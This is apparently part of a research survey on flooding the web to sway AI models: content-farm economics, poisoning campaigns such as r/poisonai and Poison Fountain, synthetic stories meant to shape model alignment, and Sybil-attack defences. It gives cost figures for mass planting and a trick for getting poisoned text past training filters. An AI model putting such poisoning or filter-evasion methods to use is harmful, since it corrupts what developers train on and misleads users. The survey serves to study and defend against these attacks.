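False advertising is easier to prove than unlawful disruption of an AI service. Chen and Zhu argue that a regulator who finds an invented ranking doesn't need to show that a chatbot repeated it or that anyone believed it. To prove disruption, the regulator would need evidence of how the seller interfered with the service and what effect that had. Because a chatbot's answers vary, Chen and Zhu recommend repeated tests over time, together with records of what the seller published and when.

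They place the main blame on the customer who orders fake rankings. They also hold a seller responsible for knowingly producing them, even if the seller calls the work a technical service. In their view, an AI company should not be liable for everything its chatbot cites, but it has duties where it controls the process, such as acting on illegal content once it finds it.

Even after the original article is removed, other sites may still have copies that a chatbot can cite. Chen and Zhu therefore propose that the offender ask those sites to delete or correct the material. They would judge the clean-up by repeating the same questions to chatbots over time.

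## AI-written content farms and the cost of flooding

One program wrote all the articles that got the fictitious Apollo-9 wristband into chatbots' answers. Content farms, which publish cheap articles in bulk, use similar software on a much larger scale. Most want advertising money and have no particular interest in models, but their spending is a good guide to what flooding the web costs.

### Counting the farms

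By March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 AI-written news and information sites, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Software from Pangram Labs detects sites where AI seems to have written a substantial portion of the text, and NewsGuard's analysts then remove any flagged by mistake. A site counts only if it looks like the work of human writers and does not clearly disclose its use of AI. In NewsGuard's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues also require strong evidence that nobody supervises the output, such as chatbot error messages left in articles.

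NewsGuard's latest count is 3,749 AI content farms in 16 languages, according to Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found 15,000 in French alone. He doesn't trust AI detectors and instead checks how many articles an author publishes in a day, whom the legal notice names, and which sites share an advertising account. NewsGuard's figure therefore covers only the sites its analysts have confirmed, and the actual number is probably far higher.

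Fewer than 300 publishers launched over three quarters of the sites on Manach's list, an average of more than 37 each.

### AutoBait

In early 2026 DoubleVerify, a company that detects advertising fraud, found more than 200 sites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs but carried the same articles and pictures. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *Inside an AI Slop Factory*, call the network AutoBait. Its operators had left their prompts in the sites' JavaScript, where anyone could read them.

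The prompt for articles is a template with blanks for the title, the length of the summary and the number of slides. Each slide gets a headline of four to seven words and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words, and the most shocking slides come first. Another prompt generates a picture for each slide that looks like a casual phone snapshot.

Some articles run to 56 slides. Nagornov and colleagues estimate that such a page costs less than $2.25, counting only the pictures at 4 cents each. The text, about 3,400 words, would add less than two cents at the model prices used below. Each slide can show eight adverts, so a reader who clicks through all 56 could see 448. If advertisers paid $1 per thousand views, five such readers would roughly cover the cost of the page. DoubleVerify estimated that one network in a related scheme could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to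 Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites*.

### Advertising money and intent

AutoBait needs human visitors, and the Pravda network hardly has any. The French farms are good at attracting visitors. According to Manach, the 250 farms recommended most often by Google's Discover feed in April reached 23 million people that month, almost 40% of the French population.

Content farms of this kind try to influence Google and advertisers. They don't count as flooding because their articles aren't written to shape a model. If a model picks up false claims from them, the influence is incidental, as with China's scripted newspapers. NewsGuard links only 358 of the 3,006 sites it counts, about 12%, to a propaganda operation, the pro-Russian Storm-1516.

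A content farm can change its purpose without changing its software. Some French operators earn money by selling links that raise other sites in search results, according to Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*, and Manach says that some link farms now serve generative engine optimization (GEO) as well. Propagandists can also use a farm's false stories. A farm called CitizenWatchReport published a false story that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and Russian state media amplified it. Articles may look the same whatever a site's purpose, so an investigator who wants to establish intent has to look at who owns and pays for the site.

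### The machine-written share of the web

The best-known estimate of the share of new articles written mainly by AI comes from Graphite, a search optimization company, which ran AI detectors on 55,400 English-language articles and lists from Common Crawl. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that this share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed around half since early 2025. When Graphite tested three detectors on 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT, they wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8%, too few to change an estimate near half by much.

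Estimates for the whole web are lower because many pages are old, but they differ. The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a detector called Open Pangram, which flagged 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026 and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages across all languages, and 32.8% of English-only pages, contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August.

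Part of the difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (*f* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*)

where *f* is the share of pages the detector flags, *a* is the share of human pages it wrongly flags, and *s* is the share of AI pages it catches. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in Pew Research Center's samples. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English text in benchmark tests. With those values, Pew's 10% becomes 12.6%, still far below 32.8%. To reach 32.8%, the detector would have to catch only about 28% of AI pages as Pew used it.

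That is possible. Visokay and colleagues used a looser setting, which wrongly flagged 4.5% of older English pages, and they excluded pages with little text. Lightly edited pages are also harder to detect than fully AI-written ones. The gap is too large to treat either figure as precise. Errors are worse in other languages, and Open Pangram caught only 36.3% of the AI text in a multilingual benchmark and wrongly flagged 28.5% of older bilingual pages.

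None of these figures measures how much of the web is content farms. AI text is most common, at 27.5%, on the sites with the fewest important links, many of which belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals. A business home page rewritten by a chatbot counts the same as an AutoBait slideshow. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) and *DeGenTWeb* (2026) come closer to measuring content farms because they classify whole websites. The 2025 study found that sites dominated by AI text were becoming more common and ranked highly in search results.

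### What a million articles cost

A 1,000-word article is roughly 1,300 tokens, so generating a million articles costs 1,300 times the model's price per million tokens. The synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used to plant beliefs give a realistic price for varied text. At 2025 prices, the researchers paid $80 for 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or $16 with a cheaper model. That is $4 or $0.80 per million tokens.

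The example below uses the cheaper model and spreads the articles over 200 new sites, about as many as AutoBait has. The prices for domains, hosting and human writers are assumed round numbers.

| Item | Assumed price | With a model | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a million articles | $0.80 per million tokens, or 1 cent a word | $1,040 | $10 million |
| Translating them into five languages | The same again for each language | $5,200 | $50 million |
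| 200 new domains | $10 a year each | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Hosting for a year | $5 a month per site | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | | $20,240 | $60 million |

One cent a word is a very low wage. At that rate, a person who wrote four articles a day, 250 days a year, would earn $10,000. It would take a thousand such people a year to write the English articles alone.

With the cheaper model, six million articles cost about a third of a cent each, and domains and hosting make up more than two thirds of the total. The more expensive model raises the total only to about $45,000. Buying ready-made sites would cost more. A reporter for 404 Media paid $365.63 for an automated news site that used ChatGPT to plagiarise, so 200 of them would cost about $73,000. Even that is far less than Clock Tower X's $46.5 million contract with Israel, so text can only be a small part of what such a client is buying.

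### What is still expensive

Getting an article onto someone else's website costs far more than writing it. The Chinese websites that CCTV investigated charge a few dozen yuan per article. At 50 yuan, or $7, a million placements would cost $7 million, more than a thousand times the cost of writing the articles.

Established domains are also scarce. Nebojša Vujinović, a Serbian DJ who runs content farms, says in WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business* that he buys up to ten established websites a day, because sites that others already link to are more likely to rank well. His purchases include a former official site of Pope Benedict XVI. Many of AutoBait's domains had belonged to legitimate owners who let the registration lapse, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). One was connected with a financial blogger who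 had died. Cheaper text does not increase the supply of such domains, and it may raise their price as more farms compete for them.

*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media buys specialist news sites and then adds thousands of machine-written articles a month. The company claimed more than 50 million page views a month in 2025, and its articles often took the top places in Google News. A follow-up by the same reporters, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites…* (2026), reports that the company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, within two weeks of the first article.

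Some systems use sources that have no established reputation. Huo (2026) found in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers drew on fake local news sites of unknown origin, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

Filters are the last obstacle. One in eighty archived documents reached the Olmo 3 mix, and at that rate each surviving article in the example would cost about 27 cents. Graf and colleagues shifted their largest model's brand preference with 5.2 million planted tokens, equivalent to 4,000 articles of this length, although post-training removed most of the effect. Getting that many articles through the filters would cost about $1,100. This calculation assumes that articles survive independently of one another, but if a developer blocks the whole domain, none of its articles survive.

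### Cheap variation

Copying an article has long cost almost nothing, but copies are easy to spot, and developers remove many of them through deduplication. Rewriting one article fifty ways used to take nearly as much work as writing fifty articles. Generating a paraphrase with a language model now costs the same as generating any other text of that length.

Content farms already publish reworded versions of the same story. Manach found sites that paraphrased real journalists' work to avoid accusations of duplicate content. He also saw one journalist publish 500 articles a day, including several versions of the same story, so that a recommendation system would be more likely to pick one up. Brown Brothers Media filled Google News with slight variations on single stories.

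Variation matters more than volume in retrieval because a model uses only a few pages for each answer (five in the first GEO experiment). A million identical copies have little effect if the search system returns only one of them, while five paraphrases on five sites could take up all five results.

Paraphrases of one report could also look like agreement between sources. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent reports would multiply the claim's odds of being true by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Ten paraphrases of one report should multiply them only by three, because the other nine add no evidence. A reader who mistakes the paraphrases for separate sources will be far too confident in the claim. Chatbots may not weigh agreement in this way, though the Apollo-9 tester hoped they would.

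Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that variation may help in training too, but it doesn't hide a common owner. Manach can still connect sites through a shared advertising account, and setting up separate accounts, servers and registrations for every site would add to the cost.

### Many floods on one subject

If flooding is this cheap, a party's rivals can afford it too. Suppose *k* parties each publish *m* pages promoting a different claim, on a subject with *r* reliable pages. Each party's share of the text is

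*m*/(*r* + *km*)

If there are 100 reliable pages and one party publishes another 100, that party has written half the text. If its costs fall tenfold and it publishes 1,000 pages instead, its share rises to 91%. But if ten parties each increase their output from 100 pages to 1,000, each party's share rises only from 9.1% to 9.9%. No party can exceed 10% unless it publishes more than the others.

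Lower costs therefore give a lone flooder more influence, but they don't do the same for each flooder when there are many. Puerto and colleagues saw a similar effect among competitors using the same GEO method. Reliable pages lose the most, with their share in the example falling from 9.1% to 1.0%, so the accurate account is not protected when flooders dilute one another's influence.

Flooders do not dilute each other's material when they promote the same claim. Ten farms that copy one false health scare because it attracts clicks all increase its share, even without coordinating. Dilution may also do little against a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share. Some subjects also attract only one flooder, and a story about American laboratories in Armenia has few competitors.

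## Activists who plant text to spoil models or improve them

Flooding is now cheap enough for activists with no commercial motive or government backing. Some plant false or broken text to make language models worse, mostly in protest at companies that copy the web without permission. Others write stories in which AI systems act well, hoping to make models behave better.

### Why people poison training data

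The most common grievance is lack of consent. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, describes two ways people retaliate against AI companies: data strikes, in which they delete or withhold their work, and data poisoning, in which they share inaccurate or subversive material. Fan fiction writers have tried both, some by taking down public stories and others by deliberately writing explicit ones. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on hiding an author's style from software, advises, "If everyone wants your data, oblige them." It presents poisoning as a response to unequal ownership of data, exploitation and violations of privacy.

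Other people fear the technology itself. The people behind Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, say on its website that they agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. The project wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", Futurism reports. An anonymous member told the technology site The Register that AI has spread too widely for anyone to stop it, and that only weapons are left. The member also said that people at major American AI companies run the project, but nobody else has confirmed this.

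Supporters don't agree on what poisoning is for. In *Poison Fountain*, a forum discussion of the project, one commenter compared it to copy protection, because companies that pay would get real data and those that scrape would get poison. Another replied that the project's website makes no such offer. A third wanted to gain time for other action against AI. These aims call for different tactics, because a company will pay for clean data only if it knows that someone is poisoning the free data, whereas sabotage works best if the company never finds out.

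Text poisoning is a small part of anti-AI activism. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 about concrete actions or tools against AI. Only 151 of these were about data poisoning. Far more were about programs such as Glaze and Nightshade, which alter pictures so that image models learn the wrong things from them. But the search did not include r/poisonai, the community behind the best-known case.

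### The rabies story

The r/poisonai community began in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers by June, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Members post absurd claims, such as that American regulators had ruled that a vanilla soy latte is a three bean soup, and reply to one another as if the claims were true. Their favourite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In a later version, Vance bit Donald Trump, who supposedly died on 7 June.

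By 25 June DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, Search Assist, was presenting Trump's death as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) reports that the summary cited an article on a site called WKNA49 and an ABC News report. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and did not mention Trump. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49, which looks like a local broadcaster, as a fake news site that itself seems to run largely on AI. The site had turned the Reddit joke into a news story, which gave the unchecked claim a second source.

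The claim reached the summary through retrieval. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and writes its answer from one or two sources. Ferdinand (2026), in *When the Internet Lies to AI*, sees no evidence that any model's parameters changed.

It is unclear how many people could have seen the false answer. A published screenshot shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which hardly anyone would type without having heard the joke. The query assumes the death and falls into a data void, where there is little reliable coverage to find. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the answer also appeared when users asked only whether the president was dead. That would be more serious, because reliable coverage of a living president is abundant. None of the reports gives the number of tests or the failure rate.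 The result also may not apply to the strongest chatbots, because DuckDuckGo's AI tools rely on other companies' models, including small ones such as GPT-5.4 nano (Dellinger, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, 2026).

DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the community is "clearly satire". People reading the posts on Reddit can tell this from the community's name, but Search Assist repeated the claim without that context.

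### Poison Fountain and decoy pages

Poison Fountain targets model training. Website owners hide links on their pages, and a crawler that follows them receives a practically endless supply of text and code from the project. The material reads normally but contains deliberate errors. This counts as flooding because one project produces text that crawlers reach through many sites.

A crawler tarpit looks similar, but its purpose is to defend a website. Nepenthes, which a developer released in January 2025, answers a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time and bandwidth. Human visitors have no reason to enter the maze, and the owner can list it as off limits in robots.txt so that only crawlers that ignore the file enter it. This defense doesn't depend on a model learning anything from the pages, so a tarpit counts as flooding only if its owner fills it with text meant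 to change a model.

Zhang and colleagues studied the output of Poison Fountain and two tarpits, and found invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples. But 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for training code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the software-sharing site GitHub. Those filters check a file's format but not whether the program is correct. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed the filters for web pages, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised that to 91.9%.

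Some of this material has already reached public collections. The researchers found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed, and one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, an open training corpus. Undisclosed addresses may have supplied more. Even if all 564 documents came from a single crawl the size of August's, they would make up about one page in four million.

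Nobody has shown that this material damaged a model. Poison Fountain draws on research in which a small amount of malicious data impaired a model, according to SC World's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. The 250-document backdoor is a poor guide to the effect of faulty code, because models also train on a vast amount of working code that uses the same functions. Developers can also run code to check whether it works, which they can't do with an essay.

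### Who bears the damage

If poisoning does work, it first harms users, who had no part in the scraping. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. Anyone can check within seconds whether the president is alive, but a subtle bug in a program or a wrong dose of a medicine is much harder to notice.

Even people who know a claim is false can misjudge its source. Tom's Guide called WKNA49 "an official news channel" in its article about the rabies error.

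Poisoning may also harm developers whom the activists didn't mean to target. The one corpus in which Zhang and colleagues found a tarpit page is free for anyone to use, including universities and small companies. Large companies can afford to license clean text and build better filters, so widespread poisoning could widen their lead over smaller ones.

The best defence of the rabies joke is that it exposed a weakness before someone exploited that weakness to spread a more believable lie. DuckDuckGo planned updates to Search Assist afterwards. But the defence would be stronger for a single test reported to the company than it is for a community that keeps posting.

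### Stories about well-behaved AI

The second kind of campaign responds to a worry that models learn bad behavior from text about AI. Novels, films and safety research often describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on this material might behave the same way when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. The researcher Alex Turner has called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing aims that conflict with what people intended.

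Some people try to improve models by writing stories about AI systems that behave well. Aaron Silverbook and his colleagues at the Hyperstition project have put together hundreds of thousands of these stories. Others write essays for future models to read.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text of this kind makes a difference. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion in midtraining, a final stage of pretraining with higher-quality text. One model had ordinary web text, and another had web text with most of the documents about AI removed. The last two had ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

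Language models wrote the synthetic documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. The researchers then asked the trained models questions that each described a scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

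This table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second column of figures shows that the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. It is weaker evidence that they behave well in general, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, which covered similar risks. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

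Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The researchers point out that many of their positive documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. A model trained on almost no text about AI lacks these examples.

All four models then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the positive documents. Post-training had removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, but their highest planting rate was a tenth of the rate in this experiment. The safety examples in the post-training data also dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the questions tested for deception and power-seeking. More relevant examples might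 narrow the gap, and the experiment did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers use.

Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. This may be because developers can more easily train away a behaviour that a model has learned to recognise. But when the researchers added negative text only late in pretraining, it caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

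### What an outside publisher cannot control

In the experiment, the researchers set the amount of planted text in the corpus, chose when the models would train on it and made sure that no filter removed it. Someone who publishes stories on the open web can't do any of these things.

One percent of the Olmo 3 mix would be about 59 billion tokens, or 42 million web pages of average length. Writing them with the cheaper model, at $0.80 per million tokens, would cost about $47,000. But if one page in eighty survived, as in that corpus overall, a publisher would need to put 3.4 billion pages online, more than Common Crawl's entire August archive. The experiment did not test whether a larger corpus needs the same share, and well-written pages might pass the filters more often.

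A developer could get much of the effect with far less text. When the researchers added positive documents only in the last 1% of training, the finished model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added the documents throughout training. The late version used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, which would cost around $400 at the same price. The main drawback was a drop of two to four points in average scores on tests of general ability.

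Offering such stories to a developer is therefore a better way to get models to learn from them. Hyperstition's stories were offered this way, and the researchers used them in parts of the midtraining experiments.

### When the text is true or the aim is good

The rabies story fails the first test for manipulation in marketing because it was false. Stories about honest machines are harder to judge because nobody presents them as fact and many people would share the writers' aim.

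Flooding cannot be wrong just because developers didn't consent to it. Bloggers don't ask OpenAI before they publish, and developers scraped their posts without permission. A signed essay addressed to future models wrongs nobody, even if no developer agreed to it. Developers can avoid tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless junk pages, by obeying robots.txt.

Users have a stronger complaint, because although they don't choose a model's training data, they can hold the developer responsible for its choices. If outsiders secretly change how a model behaves, even for the better, the developer may not know why it behaves that way, and users have nobody to hold responsible.

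Ten thousand essays under invented names misrepresent how many people hold a view, whether the aim is activism or marketing. In r/poisonai, separate people create a similar false impression of independent agreement by coordinating to tell the same lie. Although a story isn't testimony, Mayne and colleagues found that models can come to treat claims in documents labelled as fiction as true. Stories in which AI systems are always trustworthy might teach a model to assure users that AI systems can be trusted. *Alignment Pretraining* did not test this possibility.

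Hidden coordination is the most serious of these objections, because it stops developers and readers from judging the text for themselves. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same technique can look like poisoning or like a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective. People also disagree about what good conduct is, and *Alignment Pretraining* acknowledges that bad actors could use its method to instil their own values. A rule that let people secretly plant text for any cause they believe is good would also let most propagandists do so.

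Publishing a dataset openly avoids much of this problem, because developers can inspect it and decide whether to use it. *Alignment Pretraining* released its synthetic documents this way, including those about badly behaved AI, which a poorly filtered crawl could collect along with the rest.

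## What the cases have in common with Sybil attacks

Ten thousand essays under invented names mislead the same way ten product reviews from one seller do, because readers mistake one party for many. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack and have studied it since the early 2000s. Their results help explain why floods of cheap websites are hard to stop. But the theory fits some cases much better than others, because search engines and training software do more than count sources.

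### Why identities are hard to count

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur analysed peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers share work without a central server. Such a network might protect a file by storing copies on three computers. If the three are one machine under different names, the file has no extra protection. Douceur calls the party behind the names an entity and each name an identity. A computer on the network receives only messages, so it can detect identities but not how many entities are behind them.

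The computer could require every identity to do something that takes resources, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved that, because the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. He also proved that if the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources and create any number of identities.

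Vouching has a similar weakness. If the network accepts a newcomer once *q* existing members vouch for it, an attacker who controls *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that in a large network, only a central authority that certifies identities can realistically prevent the attack. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way for the authority to ensure that each entity gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive.

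A domain name is the nearest thing to an identity on the web. Douceur mentions ICANN, which coordinates domain names, as an unacknowledged authority that some systems rely on. The domain name system prevents two parties from holding the same name, but it lets one party hold as many names as it can pay for. At the $10 a year assumed earlier for content farms, a thousand names cost $10,000 a year. Subdomains, such as those of the Pravda network, cost almost nothing. Raising the price would not help much, because a fee high enough to deter a government would shut out most bloggers.

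In these cases, the American register of foreign agents is the closest thing to a certifying authority. Piro's filings connect the Hanover Institute to the Israeli government, the kind of link a Sybil attacker tries to hide. But the register covers only people who sign up, and the Russian operators did not sign up.

### Reputation and link farms

A system that can't count identities reliably might instead weight them by reputation. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that every system in a large class, the symmetric reputation systems, is open to Sybil attacks. A reputation system here is a function that takes a network of links, each expressing some trust, and gives every member a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that swapping two members' positions also swaps their scores.

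To see why, suppose a symmetric function ranks Alice above Mallory. Mallory creates a false identity for every member of the network and links them to one another exactly as the real members are linked. The network now has two identical halves, with the false Alice in the same position in one as the real Alice in the other. A symmetric function must give both Alices the same score, so Mallory now controls an identity that ranks as high as the real Alice. The argument fails only for a function that gives everyone the same score, which would be useless. Loiseau (2016) notes in *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides, that the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity and so cannot copy the whole network.

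PageRank, which scores web pages by their incoming links, is symmetric. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the score of a page *p* as

r(*p*) = α Σ r(*q*)/ω(*q*) + (1 − α)/*N*

where the sum covers the pages *q* that link to *p*, ω(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. The last term gives every page a small score even if nobody links to it. A link farm collects these small scores. If someone creates *m* pages that nobody links to, each with a single link to the same target, the target's score is

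(1 − α)(1 + α*m*)/*N*

With 1,000 such pages, the target scores 851 times as much as a page without links.

TrustRank removes the score that every page gets automatically. Human experts choose a set of good sites, called seeds, and only the seeds receive the last term. Trust then passes along links from the seeds, shrinking at each step. A link farm gets no trust from its own pages, however many it has, until a trusted site links to it. The function is no longer symmetric, because it treats the seeds differently from other sites.

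Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. One of them examined 1,250 candidate seeds and kept 178, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, company or government department. The team divided the sites into groups by score and checked a sample from each. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none. The researcher who chose the seeds also judged which sampled sites were spam, which could have biased the result.

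More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, so all of them, legitimate or not, got a trust score of zero. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this unimportant because such sites rank low anyway. The zero score matters more in a data void, where an obscure site may have the only accurate page.

Spammers can also trick honest people into linking to their pages. Some copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, partly to attract links that would raise the rank of their spam pages. The leaked Russian plan to clone Wikipedia for Armenian readers relied on the same idea. A real newspaper that links to a Pravda article as a source passes trust to the network in the way TrustRank's designers feared.

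Other asymmetric methods offer stronger guarantees. Loiseau describes PathRank, which orders members by their shortest path from a chosen starting point. Every path to an attacker's false identities goes through the attacker, so they are further away and can't improve the attacker's position. The guarantee depends on somebody choosing the starting point, and people who disagree about which sources to trust will choose differently.

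### Limiting false identities by honest links

Defences based on social graphs limit an attacker's influence by the number of links it has to honest users. An attacker can create a million accounts and connect them to one another, but it has to persuade real users to accept each link to their accounts. Researchers call these links between false and honest accounts attack edges. If there are few of them, an algorithm can look for the bottleneck between the cluster of false accounts and the rest of the network.

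Yu, Shi and colleagues write in *DSybil* that such methods can at best limit the number of accepted false identities to about the number of attack edges. That is a strong limit when most honest people take part, but often only 1% of users vote on a given item. Suppose a network has a million users with ten links each, and 10,000 of them vote. An attacker who takes over 1,000 accounts gains up to 10,000 attack edges, which could let in about as many false identities as there are honest voters. A subject that only a few honest writers cover is exposed in the same way.

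Real social networks also violate the assumptions behind these defences. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, found that honest users form tight local communities with loose connections between them. A small honest community can therefore look like a cluster of false accounts, and the same could be true of a few websites in a minority language. The survey also found that sophisticated defences failed against crude attacks on RenRen, a Chinese social network. It suggests that each user should settle for a list of trustworthy accounts instead of trying to classify everyone.

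*DSybil* instead builds trust from each voter's record. After reading a recommended story, the user reports whether it was good, and the system gradually gives more weight to voters whose past choices were helpful. In tests based on a year of data from the news site Digg, about 12% of recommendations were bad even with up to 10 billion false voters per story, against an average of 1,239 honest ones. This method would be hard to apply to chatbots, because a user who asks about an unfamiliar subject often can't tell whether the answer was right.

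### Why agreement has to be independent

These defences matter because people treat agreement among sources as evidence. Ten reports that agree are strong evidence if they are independent, but no better than one if they all paraphrase the same article.

Most real sources fall between these extremes. Suppose *n* sources each estimate some quantity equally well, and any two sources' errors have a correlation of *c*. By a standard result in statistics, averaging them is as informative as averaging

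*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent sources. With *c* at 0.1, which is a weak correlation, a thousand sources are worth about ten. More sources can never raise that number above 1/*c*. When every source copies the same original, *c* is 1 and the thousand are worth one.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated the effect of treating reports with a shared origin as independent. In one test, 16 reports all came from one original source. A method that treated them as independent gave a range that contained the true value 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that accounted for their shared origin. The gap narrowed as the number of original sources rose towards 16, with the number of reports unchanged.

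To avoid the mistake, a reader has to know where each report got its evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) calls this origin an evidence root and notes that it depends on the claim. Two articles about a company may rely on the same leaked memo for its losses but on separate interviews for its plans. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the roots from the text alone, because the same words could have come from one source or from several. Douceur's computer has the same difficulty counting entities from their messages.

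The number of documents can sway a language model even when the words don't change. Liu and colleagues took four short extracts from one document and gave them to small open models as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting them into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, relative to a prepared opposing answer. Merging extracts from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. The test did not let the models decline to answer, so it probably overstates the effect on a chatbot that can express doubt.

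*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models normally favoured sources that seemed more credible, but that repeating information could reverse this preference. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem. Both studies gave models conflicting claims, which is the situation a flooder hopes to create on a contested subject.

### A worked example

Counting every page equally is the simplest way to see what false identities can achieve. With *h* honest pages and *k* planted ones, the planted share is *k*/(*h* + *k*), the formula used earlier for data voids. Suppose a party publishes 1,000 pages on 10 domains in a data void that has only three honest pages, each on its own domain.

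| How the system counts | Planted votes | Honest votes | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page, on a well-covered subject | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Every page, in a data void | 1,000 | 3 | 99.7% |
| One vote per domain, in the same void | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| The same, with planted domains weighted at 0.01 | 0.1 | 3 | 3% |
| The same weights, with 1,000 planted domains | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| All domains weighted at 0.01, with 10 planted domains | 0.1 | 0.03 | 77% |

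Counting domains instead of pages makes the size of each site irrelevant, but ten planted domains still outvote three honest ones. The low weight protects the honest pages, though the last two rows show two ways it can fail. First, the flooder can buy more domains. Getting half the vote at a weight of 0.01 takes *h*/0.01, or 300, domains, which would cost $3,000 a year at $10 each. Second, the system may be unable to tell an honest newcomer from a planted site and give both the low weight, which returns the planted share to 77%.

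This model describes vote counting, and a neural network can behave very differently, as Lee and Kim (2026) show in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*. They gave a language model with 72 billion parameters ten passages for each question. Six supported a false answer, two supported the correct one, and two were filler. In a simple vote, the false answer would have received 75% of the support and won every time. The language model gave that answer in 22.8% of cases when the six passages varied in wording, and in only 4.0% when they were nearly identical.

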